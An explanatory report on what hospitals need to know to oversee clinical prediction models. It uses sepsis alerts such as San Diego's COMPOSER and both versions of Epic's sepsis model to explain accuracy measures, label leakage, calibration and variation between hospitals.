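# What information deployers need to oversee predictive models in clinical care

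## What is a clinical prediction model, and who oversees it?

A clinical prediction model is software that takes data about a patient and estimates how likely an event is, such as sepsis within hours or a return to hospital within a month of going home. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the most common example in this field because early antibiotics and fluids save lives and the early signs are easy to miss. Unlike a checklist, a prediction model gets its rule from data. ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, defines a "predictive decision support intervention" as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces an output that supports a decision. A neural network trained on old patient records fits this definition. Ouellette points out in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial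 Intelligence* that the SOFA score, a standard scale of organ failure, probably does not, because experts agreed on its rules in advance.

Most US hospitals now use such models, and most of those hospitals use at least some that they did not build. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models with their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using them, 80% had models from the company that supplies their record software, 52% had models from another outside firm, and 50% had some of their own. Hospitals that belong to a larger system were more likely to have predictive models (86%) than independent hospitals (37%). These figures are estimates, since about half of the hospitals surveyed replied.

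### One prediction, from record to bedside

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes each step between a patient's data and a nurse's reply for COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in the emergency departments of UC San Diego Health.

Every hour, a computing platform outside the record system pulls the latest data on each patient in the department: laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines. A neural network turns these data into a score for the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the training data, because of a typing error or an unfamiliar kind of case, the software marks the patient as "indeterminate".

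The system raises an alert when a patient's score exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. The San Diego team set theirs so that the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also raised more false alarms.

When a score crosses the threshold, the platform records it in the patient's chart with the features that raised it. An alert appears the next time a nurse opens the chart, except for some patients, such as those on comfort care or already being treated for sepsis. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment or tests are under way, or that a physician will be told immediately. If the nurse chooses the last answer, they can message the physician from within the alert. Each answer silences the alert for that patient for 8 or 12 hours. Clinicians decide what to do next, including whether to start antibiotics.

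Over the first five months, the system produced about 235 alerts a month, and nurses chose to notify a physician in a little over half of them. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with a statistically projected 11.4% for the same period without the alert. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study had no concurrent comparison group and deaths fell clearly at only one of the two sites. The result also reflects the team's choices about the alert threshold, when to silence alerts and who would receive them. The team sent alerts to nurses because they open charts more often than emergency physicians, who may have 15 to 20 patients each. Another hospital could install the same neural network but end up with a different tool if it made different choices.

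### What each party can see and change

In San Diego, people who built the model worked at the institution that used it. Usually the developer and the deployer are separate organisations. The developer builds or supplies the model, and the deployer, here a hospital or health system, puts it to use. The clinician is the person who gets the alert.

Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, is a typical developer. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Such a developer can see the training data, the model's internals and the results of its own tests, and it can rewrite the model. But it has no patients of its own, so it needs a hospital's records to tell whether an alert there was right.

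The deployer has those records, and it has more control over the model than one might expect. Epic recommends a threshold for a first evaluation but leaves the final choice to each health system (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A health system can also have the model reweighted to fit its own patients, or run it silently, with the scores hidden from clinicians. But it can't freely inspect a proprietary model, so it depends on what the developer is willing to share about it. Developers can share information quite informally. For Epic's own test results on the second version, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

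The clinician is the only one of the three who sees the patient, and can act on an alert or dismiss it. But a clinician can hardly judge the model. The San Diego model produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and earlier tests suggested that about one in five would be correct. At that rate, an average nurse sees one correct alert about every three months, which is far too few to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

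Evaluating the model therefore falls to whoever can examine results across many patients, which in practice means the hospital as an institution. When Chang and colleagues asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, 66% of hospitals using them named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. Three quarters named more than one body. This could mean that several bodies check the models, or that each assumes another is doing the work.

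### Certification, the federal lever on developers

One way the federal government influences this arrangement is through a programme, run by ONC since 2010, that certifies health record software against a list of criteria. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) repeats that the programme is voluntary, so companies may sell uncertified software. Hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified products, however, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays less to hospitals that fail to report their data using certified technology. *CY 2024 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Requirements*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out this condition. According to ONC, 99.4% of non-federal acute care hospitals had a certified record system in 2024, and three developers supplied more than four in five hospitals, with Epic alone supplying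 half. A new certification criterion therefore applies to a small number of companies but affects the software used in nearly every hospital in the country, although hospitals remain free to ignore whatever the companies produce to meet it.

ONC used this lever in its HTI-1 rule to make developers disclose information about the predictive models they supply. Under ONC's timeline (2023), those duties began in January 2025. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that a later rule, HTI-5, removes these duties. HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

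### How to say how good a model is

Much of the information deployers need comes as a few statistical measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both start from the number of correctly flagged patients. For a sepsis model, sensitivity divides that number by the number of patients with sepsis, while positive predictive value divides it by the number of patients flagged.

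These measures change with the threshold, whereas the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any single threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rate at which the event occurs. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten will have the event. A model can rank patients well and still overstate every risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a 2024 guidance paper, recommends assessing ranking, calibration and usefulness for decisions, and warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. Yet studies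 report calibration less often than ranking. Some scores are not meant as probabilities. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues note that a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk.

### Why the AUROC does not give the number of false alerts

The AUROC is perhaps the most common figure in the literature on early warning scores, and a hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert may have little other evidence. But the hospital needs to know how many of the alerts will be false. That depends on how common the condition is among its patients (the prevalence), which the AUROC does not measure.

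A hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 admissions at two hospitals. Sepsis is present in 7% of patients at one hospital and 2% at the other.

| | 7% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 560 | 160 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 930 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | about 38% | about 14% |

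The number of false alerts hardly moves, because nearly everyone is free of sepsis at both hospitals. The number of true alerts drops by 400. Staff at the first hospital would meet fewer than two false alerts for each true one, and staff at the second would meet about six, from a model whose sensitivity and specificity are exactly the same. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula:

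positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The spread in the example is realistic. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems and found sepsis in 2.2% to 7.1% of hospital encounters, depending on the system. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUROC 0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). But at thresholds that caught 60% of cases at each site, the positive predictive value was 20% at MetroHealth and 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was about three times as common.

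Besides leaving out prevalence, the AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate this with two invented scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93. At a threshold that catches 85% of deteriorating patients, it raises 16 alerts a day per 100 inpatients, and about 11% of them are correct. The second has an AUROC of 0.88, but it can be set to a threshold that catches 70% of deteriorating patients with 6 alerts a day, 30% of which are correct. A short-staffed ward might well prefer the second score despite its lower AUROC.

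Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a positive predictive value under 50% can be acceptable when the missed event may kill and the check that follows an alert is brief. At 20%, staff assess five patients to find one case. San Diego ran its model at about that level, and its nurses kept responding. The same value would be much less acceptable if each alert led straight to antibiotics. Romero-Brufau and colleagues advise reporting sensitivity at each usable threshold together with a measure of workload: the positive predictive value, the number of patients to assess per case found, or the expected number of alerts per day.

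Even then, a hospital has to ask how the figures were counted. In the worked example, each admission has one chance to trigger an alert, whereas Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy of Epic's model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, with an alert threshold of 25. Counting each hospitalisation once, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. They then used the same model, patients and threshold to check, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figures are probably closer to what a clinician experiences on shift.

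### The four decisions of a deployer

A deployer's oversight comes down to four decisions, and each calls for somewhat different information.

Whether to adopt the model, and for which patients, depends on how it has performed on patients like the hospital's own and whether the hospital has the staff to answer the alerts.

Configuring a model means setting the threshold, choosing who receives the alert, and deciding how long a dismissed alert stays silent and whether to tune the model to local data. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of model. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so a setting borrowed from another hospital may behave quite differently. Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing alerts to reduce their number. But when Tuttle and colleagues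 simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms probably suppressed later alerts, closer to the time when sepsis began.

Monitoring starts once the model is in use, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. The San Diego team recalculated sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks and checked the incoming data for unusual shifts.

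The last decision is when to switch the model off or replace it. This is easier if the hospital has agreed in advance what result would trigger the decision. The San Diego team set performance levels below which it would retrain its model, and had not needed to do so by the time of publication. Elsewhere, old models remain in use. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it outperformed the first at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version.

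## What went wrong with the Epic sepsis model?

By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were running Epic's first sepsis model. That year a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation. The model was poor at ranking patients by their risk of sepsis, and its scores did not match the actual risks. A second Michigan study, in 2024, found that most of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis and begun treatment.

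### What the first version predicted

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The encounters came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the types of input as demographics, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The medications included antibiotics, which clinicians order when they already suspect an infection.

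To train a sepsis model, a developer must decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic counted the patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and it set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains two problems with this in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. First, billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Second, the model learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. If clinicians caught a case six hours late, the training data put the onset six hours late too, even though the tool is meant to warn clinicians early.

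Epic supplied the model as part of its record software. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers used the model and that Epic's documentation listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic suggested alert thresholds between 5 and 8.

### The 2021 Michigan study

The Michigan team examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of systemic inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this standard, 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%, involved sepsis.

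The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The team also found poor calibration. Fierce Healthcare reports that at Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients, caught 33% of the sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have had to assess eight patients to find one who developed sepsis at any point in the stay. If they had reassessed patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

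The team then counted how many of the correct alerts concerned patients whom clinicians were slow to treat. The model caught 843 sepsis cases, but 660 of those patients received timely antibiotics anyway. The alert might have made a difference for the other 183. (They are 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, not 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, as press accounts tend to say.) Since the model flagged about 7,000 hospitalisations, staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment was running late. This figure is probably more useful to a hospital than the AUROC, and it makes the model look a good deal worse.

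### How late predictions inflate accuracy

The 2021 study counted scores up to the moment a patient met the definition of sepsis. But physicians who see a fever and falling blood pressure suspect an infection and order tests and antibiotics before the patient meets that definition. An alert that arrives between those orders and that moment counts as an early warning in the statistics, even though it gives the physician no new information.

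The inflation arises because the score can rise after clinicians start treating for sepsis. Suppose a patient arrives with a mild fever and a score of 4. A physician suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and a lactate test, which measures a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues. A nurse gives antibiotics, which the model uses as an input, and the score climbs to 14. An hour later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, and by the next day, in intensive care, the score is 45. Evaluators who want one score per stay usually take the highest in the period they study. Over the entire stay, that is 45. If they stop when the patient meets the formal definition, it is 14, which is still above the alert threshold, so the model is credited with catching the case. Only if they stop at the physician's first order do they record the 4 and count the case as missed. Patients without sepsis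 get fewer such orders, so their scores tend to stay low, and the model seems to separate the two groups well.

Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect using data from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They evaluated the same model on the same patients with three cut-off times. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, if one came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

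| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the definition and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's AUROC was 0.47, which is no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis (its positive predictive value), roughly the same share as if the hospital had flagged patients at random.

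The strictest cut-off matters because clinicians at Michigan usually acted before patients met the sepsis criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, they placed at least one of the four orders before that point. When they ordered antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. The model's performance fell most when Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered a blood culture (AUROC 0.53), a test that often reflects a strong suspicion of sepsis. It barely changed when they counted only predictions made before an order for fluids (0.61). Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, says in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspects some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

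Part of the drop may have occurred because any model does worse earlier in a stay, when it has less data. The typical record of a patient with sepsis held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first order, against 79 when the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the model's dependence on what clinicians had already done. They built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the stricter test, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A crude reading is that more than half of the drop in Epic's model came from predicting earlier with less data, and the rest from its dependence on clinicians' actions. Either way, the hospital gets no useful warning. The study covers a single medical centre, though, and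 Kamran and colleagues note that definitions of sepsis remain in dispute.

The first version's timing was also poor elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

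### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. It said the researchers had used a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration", which would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy measurements.

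The argument about the threshold is weak. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for its real alerts, which is within Epic's suggested range. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than the 33% of sepsis cases it did catch. The AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

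Tuning has a similar problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the model as a regression with static coefficients. A hospital could decide when an alert fired and who received it, but if the coefficients stayed fixed, those choices could not change how the model ranked patients.

Epic's argument about definitions is stronger. Singh himself said that the company's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. But the 2024 results suggest that the timing of the scores mattered more than which patients were counted as having sepsis. At the hospital where the first study had found an AUROC of 0.63, Kamran and colleagues used a clinical definition of sepsis and got 0.87 by counting every score up to discharge, which is above the range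 in Epic's documentation. A figure like 0.83 can therefore be accurate even if the model gives no early warning.

Epic's supporting evidence had the same weakness. MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic cited a preprint from Colorado in its defence. In that study, Bennett and colleagues, one of whom was an Epic employee, examined 8,206 hospitalisations at five hospitals and identified sepsis by billing codes. Epic's model did better than the hospitals' existing warning score, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62, and its positive predictive value at a threshold of 5 was 44%. But by those codes 18% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. At Michigan's rate of 7%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 21%. The score also reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. Bennett and colleagues reported this delay in 2019,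 and added that some of it may have arisen because the model did not run in emergency departments.

### Three separate faults

The Epic sepsis model had three faults. A hospital would detect them in different ways and could not repair all of them. Accounts of the case often group them together by saying only that the model was inaccurate.

A hospital needs better inputs, new weights or another model to fix poor ranking of patients by risk, such as the AUROC of 0.63 reported in 2021. Moving the alert threshold doesn't change the ranking.

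Poor calibration misleads anyone who takes the score at face value. Bennett and colleagues described the first version's score as an estimated probability, so a clinician could reasonably have read a 20 as a 20% risk. A hospital with enough data can fix this by mapping each score to the sepsis rate it observes among its own patients with that score. If the mapping keeps the scores in the same order, the AUROC does not change. Calibration may be the least serious of the three problems for a hospital that uses the score only to trigger an alert at a fixed cut-off, provided that it sets the cut-off from local data.

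Poor timing means that correct predictions come too late to change what anyone does. A model with this problem can still have a high AUROC for the whole stay and well-calibrated scores, so the only way to detect poor timing is to compare the time of each alert with the time of the clinicians' own actions.

### Evidence that the alert helped

Despite this, the best-designed study of the first version found a benefit. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland from August to December 2019. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, the care teams of 285 patients received the model's alerts, while the system recorded alerts for another 313 patients without sending them. Patients whose care teams received the alerts got antibiotics sooner. After five months, the team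 judged it unethical to keep withholding the alerts and switched them on for everyone in the department, according to AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, an account by people who worked on the project.

The model did no better than chance before the first order at Michigan, yet it sped up treatment in a trial in Cleveland. It may have worked better there. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study of a safety-net hospital's emergency department, by Currey and Tarabichi, in which the first version had an AUROC of 0.77. The alerts also went to pharmacists, not only to physicians and nurses. Hospitals can lose a lot of time between suspecting sepsis and giving the first dose, so an alert that adds nothing to the diagnosis can still prompt a pharmacist to act sooner. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director similarly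 called the warning system "only the first step" and credited the team's workflow. Because the trial tested the model and workflow together, it can't show how much the model contributed. It was also small, took place at one site and ended early, and trials that stop early because the results look good tend to overstate the effect.

The other evidence on the first version is mixed. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after one hospital introduced the alert and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterwards. Among patients who scored 5 or more before receiving suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. Dutta and colleagues are sceptical because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital in the middle of a sepsis campaign may start to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve. Kamran and colleagues also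 cite work by Burgin and colleagues, who found no improvement in the time to antibiotics with Epic's model.

Other sepsis alerts may do better than this one did. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and followed patient outcomes at several hospitals after introducing it. Drawing on two studies of the system, Halamka and Cerrato concluded in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) that sepsis algorithms may be ready for "prime time". Deaths also fell after the introduction of COMPOSER, the San Diego model, but there was no concurrent comparison group. Neither system was randomised, so we can't rule out that care improved for other reasons. Dutta and colleagues observe that thousands of sepsis models have been published but that relatively few studies have shown any clinical impact.

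### The second version

Epic changed several things its critics had complained about. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents that recommended hospitals train the new model on their own data before using it. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. The new model's training target is Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, instead of adding up fixed weights.

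The second version of the Epic sepsis model ranks patients by risk more accurately than the first. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, which is the fairest comparison available. AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%.

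The timing also seems to have improved. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. This is the strongest evidence that Epic fixed the worst fault of the first version. However, the alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 uses to identify cases, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers checked for a rise in sepsis rates after the switch and found none.

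Dutta and colleagues avoided this complication by running the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The AUROC varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition, and 0.94 with the definition behind Medicare's quality measure.

They also repeated the test of early predictions and reported no significant loss of performance, but their numbers are less reassuring. For Sepsis-3, they set the onset at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first, so discarding the predictions made after either was ordered removes very little, and the AUROC could hardly have fallen. The lactate test is a better check because lactate is not part of that onset time. When they discarded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. This drop is hard to interpret because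 a measure of precision rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38. That would happen if the remaining patients were sicker and more of them had sepsis, and such patients are harder for any model to rank. It is therefore still unclear how well the model performs at these hospitals before clinicians act.

The mix of patients also affects the overall AUROC. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where the need for a warning is greater, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Comparing the 0.63 from 2021, which came from hospitalised patients, with the 0.89 from 2026 therefore exaggerates the improvement.

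Calibration is still poor. The score, read as a percentage, differed from the observed rate of sepsis by about 5 percentage points on average, when only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. False alarms also remain common. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model flagged 21% of encounters, and 11% of those flags were correct. The positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

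Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, a restriction that the first version did not have. Wong and colleagues excluded sepsis cases that met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, which made up between 10% and 30% of cases at the four health systems they studied. The share was highest at Michigan, where a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

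A warning a few hours before the formal onset of sepsis may still be later than clinicians would want. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, while the median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before it. Clinicians may well suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case in a survey than when working on a busy ward, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. Still, a developer that trains a model on the formal onset is training it to predict a time that many physicians would consider too late to start treatment.

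### What hospitals did not know when they switched the model on

By Epic's account, hospitals that adopted the first version could look up its formula and inputs, and a careful reader would have noticed that the inputs included antibiotics. But the hospitals did not know how accurate the model was for predictions made before a clinician's first order. Epic's documentation did not report this, and Kamran and colleagues wrote in 2024, seven years after Colorado's health system obtained its licence, that no researchers had previously investigated it.

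Hospitals also did not know how the stated AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 would translate to the sepsis definitions that Medicare and the CDC use to judge them, or to their own patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that performance varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the number of alerts also changed, surging when the pandemic began.

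The most practical unknown was how many alerts staff would have to answer for each patient whose treatment was running late. At Michigan it was about 38. Epic could not have told a hospital its own number, because that depends on how quickly the hospital's clinicians already give antibiotics. A hospital could have worked it out by running the model for a few months without showing staff the alerts, then comparing the alert times with its medication records.

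## Why does a model's accuracy change between hospitals and over time?

A published accuracy figure describes how a model performed on one group of patients, in one place, over one period. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no such test can show that a model works in general. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure and record things differently, and all of this changes over time. Problems may also arise because a developer trained the model to predict something other than what the hospital cares about, or because the model's predictions change the care that determines the outcome. A developer could find some of these problems before selling the model, but others appear only in a hospital's own data.

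### Measuring calibration

When a model is used at a new hospital or as it ages, its calibration usually worsens more than its ranking of patients by risk. Three numbers measure how far off the predicted risks are.

The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected events. The expected number is the sum of the predicted risks, so 1,000 patients with an average predicted risk of 8% give 80 expected events. If 52 events occur, the ratio is 0.65 and the model overestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues report the same average ratio for a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, pooled over 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. But at a new hospital, the ratio could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.23 and 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

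A ratio of 1 means only that the predictions are right on average. A model can overstate the risk of high-risk patients, understate the risk of low-risk patients, and still get the total right. Analysts look for this by comparing predictions with outcomes in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the equation that analysts fit to the data:

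log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the predicted risk

Here α is the calibration intercept, ideally 0, and β is the calibration slope, ideally 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain how to read them in *Calibration*. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, often because the model has learned chance patterns in its training data. With a slope of 0.63 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% is really about 80%, and a predicted risk of 10% about 20%. If the analyst fixes the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept, a negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk overall, and a positive one means that it underestimates risk.

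As an example, suppose that at some hospital every patient's true log-odds lie 0.75 below the prediction. The intercept is then −0.75 and the slope is 1. A predicted risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.386. Subtracting 0.75 gives −2.136, which converts back to a risk of about 10.6%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 7.7% |
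| 20% | 10.6% |
| 27% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 32.1% |

If clinicians treat everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more, they are treating patients whose true risk is about 7.7% or more. To treat at a true risk of 15%, they would have to raise the threshold to about 27%. The AUROC is unaffected by this error, because subtracting the same amount from every patient's log-odds does not change their order. The error does affect the ratio of observed to expected events, but that ratio also depends on who the patients are. It is about a half among patients with a predicted risk of 5% and nearly two thirds among those with a predicted risk of 50%.

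Real models make errors nearly like this one. *Validation of prediction models*, a study of patients hospitalised with heart failure, found that the effects of the predictors hardly varied between hospitals or periods, while the baseline risk varied substantially. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* (2026) tested a score that estimates the chance that a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In this Taiwanese city, the intercept was +0.71 and the slope was 0.90, not clearly different from 1. The error is almost as large as the one in the example, but in the opposite direction. If the slope were exactly 1, a predicted 20% would correspond to an actual chance of about 34%.

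Such errors can change how many people get treated. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20% risk, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

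### Different patients

Prevalence affects the share of alerts that are correct even if a model ranks patients equally well everywhere. In practice, how well a model ranks patients also varies. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested Epic's first sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients.

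Some researchers have concluded that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. This is only partly convincing. The models may rank patients by risk more accurately there, but sepsis is also rarer, so a larger share of the alerts may still be false.

The second version of Epic's model shows a similar pattern. Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth, where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department (72% and 60%). The AUROCs were lower at Michigan (0.82) and Oregon (0.85), where fewer than half of cases began there. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is probably harder to predict, because it arises in patients who already have abnormal results for other reasons. Dutta and colleagues found the same difference within a single health system. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was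 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

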